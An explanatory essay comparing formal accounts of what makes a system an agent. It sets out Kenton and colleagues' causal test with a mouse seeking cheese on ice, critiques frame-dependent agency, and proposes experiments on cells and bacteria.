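Garrabrant distinguishes boundaries from frames in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022). A boundary divides the contents of one world into inside and outside, while a frame divides the ways the world could go into options and environment states. In a frame, every option can occur with every environment state, but the inside of a cell can't always vary independently of its surroundings. If the receptor were always accurate and the nutrient never changed, a stored "nutrient" would never occur without the nutrient.

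Unlike the cell's present state, its rule for responding to its receptor could be combined with any environment. We could make such rules the rows of a matrix, as with the umbrella carrier's policies. But the cell in our record follows only one rule, so finding its boundary doesn't give us the other rows.

### A mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes the causal approach, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

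They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it chooses right, and 30% if it chooses left.

The experimenter changes the ice or the placing of the cheese, and lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials:

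| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% | left |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% | right |

If the mouse's policy follows the last column, it responds to both the ice and the cheese. Two further interventions show why. First, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then ignores changes to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. Next, the experimenter goes back to the original way of giving out cheese but puts the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice. If the mouse now ignores changes to the cheese as well, it had been adapting because of its choice's effects. These results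 identify the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

It matters that the mouse can learn of the changes, because even a clever mouse will go the wrong way if the experimenter moves the cheese once without warning.

This partly answers Shah's objection. We don't need to know in advance who is making decisions or what they want. This also works if the laws are deterministic, since we can use them to work out how the same mouse would behave in a different arrangement. Unlike Emmy, we make this comparison from outside, so we don't have to predict ourselves.

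Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot work toward the same goal, the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

The result can also depend on how much of a system's history we include. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for programs trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not.

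*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when its surroundings get warmer, because warmth usually means that oxygen is about to run out. If warmth comes to predict plentiful oxygen instead, bacteria can evolve a weaker response. This resembles the experiment with the mouse, except that the lineage adapts over generations. An individual bacterium with a fixed response would fail the test for this behaviour, but the bacterium together with its evolution would pass.

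### Choosing the variables

The test starts with a list of variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that its results depend on that list. The mouse's position looks like its goal if we leave the cheese out of the model, and like its decision if we leave out the mouse's choice. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing variables, such as making sure we know how to measure and change each one, but no procedure for getting from a record of molecules to "mouse" and "cheese".

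Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. In one kind of learning program, an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of this program contains two agents, because the actor's goal is to pick actions that the critic rates highly, while the critic's goal is to predict reward accurately. A coarser model contains only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

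*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent if the model has separate variables for how each part works, such as the slipperiness of the ice, but finds none in essentially the same causal model without them. The paper therefore defines goal-directedness in ordinary causal models and treats it as a matter of degree.

### Relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take this dependence much further. They argue that whether any system is an agent depends on a "reference frame", which here means a set of prior commitments and not a Cartesian frame. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that we can judge none of them without first settling something else:

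| Condition | What we have to settle first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What counts as inside | A person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include | A bird flapping its wings, compared with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A rock that "aims" to roll downhill |
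| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

They conclude that agency is relative too, because it requires all four conditions, and they call the commitments arbitrary. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

The argument that commitments are needed is convincing, but the argument that they are arbitrary is less so, partly because some of its premises are weaker than its conclusion. On the source of action, for instance, Abel and colleagues claim only that in some cases two plausible lists of variables give opposite results. This shows that some systems are borderline. It doesn't show that the result for a mouse would change under every plausible alternative, or that any reasonable list would turn the rock in the pipe into an agent.

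Their evidence about boundaries is also mixed. They cite Jiang, who showed that value functions change with the boundary. But Jiang also found that many learning algorithms behave exactly the same wherever one draws it, and developed an analysis whose guarantees don't depend on it. Moving the boundary can therefore change some descriptions of the system without changing what the system does.

The case for relative goals draws on the well-known result that behaviour alone can't rule out a goal that values every outcome equally, because such a goal is consistent with anything a system does. Interventions can tell us more. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always gives the setting for 20 degrees. We could describe it as wanting the room at 20 degrees, and a working thermostat fits the same description, but if we open a window, only the working one responds. That difference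 doesn't depend on which goals we find meaningful.

The two verdicts on adaptation rely on different meanings of the word. A fixed rule adapts if adapting means varying its output with its input, but not if it means changing the rule itself. Either meaning gives a definite answer. Similarly, in physics, a car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but whether it hits another car does not. To show that agency is like speed and not like a collision, Abel and colleagues would need to show that nothing relevant to agency stays the same across reasonable frames.

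They leave open how to choose a frame but, following Dennett, suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. But if one frame predicts a system much better than its rivals, the choice is no longer arbitrary, even if the observer still has to make it.

Horibe and Suzuki come closer to defending a privileged description. They distinguish the way an observer simplifies a system from the way the system simplifies itself. A cell's signalling network can't respond to every difference between its molecules, and its own reactions determine which differences have an effect. These distinctions then constrain what the molecules do. If Horibe and Suzuki are right, the cell's chemistry could supply the level of description that a theorist using frames has to choose.

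The proposal is promising because it involves looking for the level in the mechanism itself, but it is not yet a method for finding agents. Horibe and Suzuki accept that an observer still has to discover the relevant variables. They also accept that artificial systems can simplify internally, so internal simplification can't be enough for the self-generated goals they attribute to living things.

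### Evidence that could decide

One way to compare the two views would be to apply several methods to the same record of the pond water, without specifying where the membrane is. One method could look for the least leakage, another for parts that repair themselves, and a third for parts that would act differently if their actions had different effects. If all of them picked out the cell under many choices of variables, this would be strong evidence for a privileged boundary. None of the work described here includes such a comparison.

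Abel and colleagues' view would gain support if two frames gave the same boundary and predicted the effects of every intervention equally well, but gave different answers about whether the system inside was an agent. It would also gain support if slight changes in the variables reversed the answer for ordinary animals as easily as for thermostats. Finding several boundaries wouldn't by itself support their view, since a cell can be one agent and the organism around it another.

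An experiment could partly answer this for the bacterium. Researchers could reverse the link between warmth and oxygen and follow single cells to see whether any changes its response within its lifetime. If some do, the individual cell passes the causal test for this behaviour. If only later generations change, the answer depends on whether we count the bacterium's evolution as part of the system.
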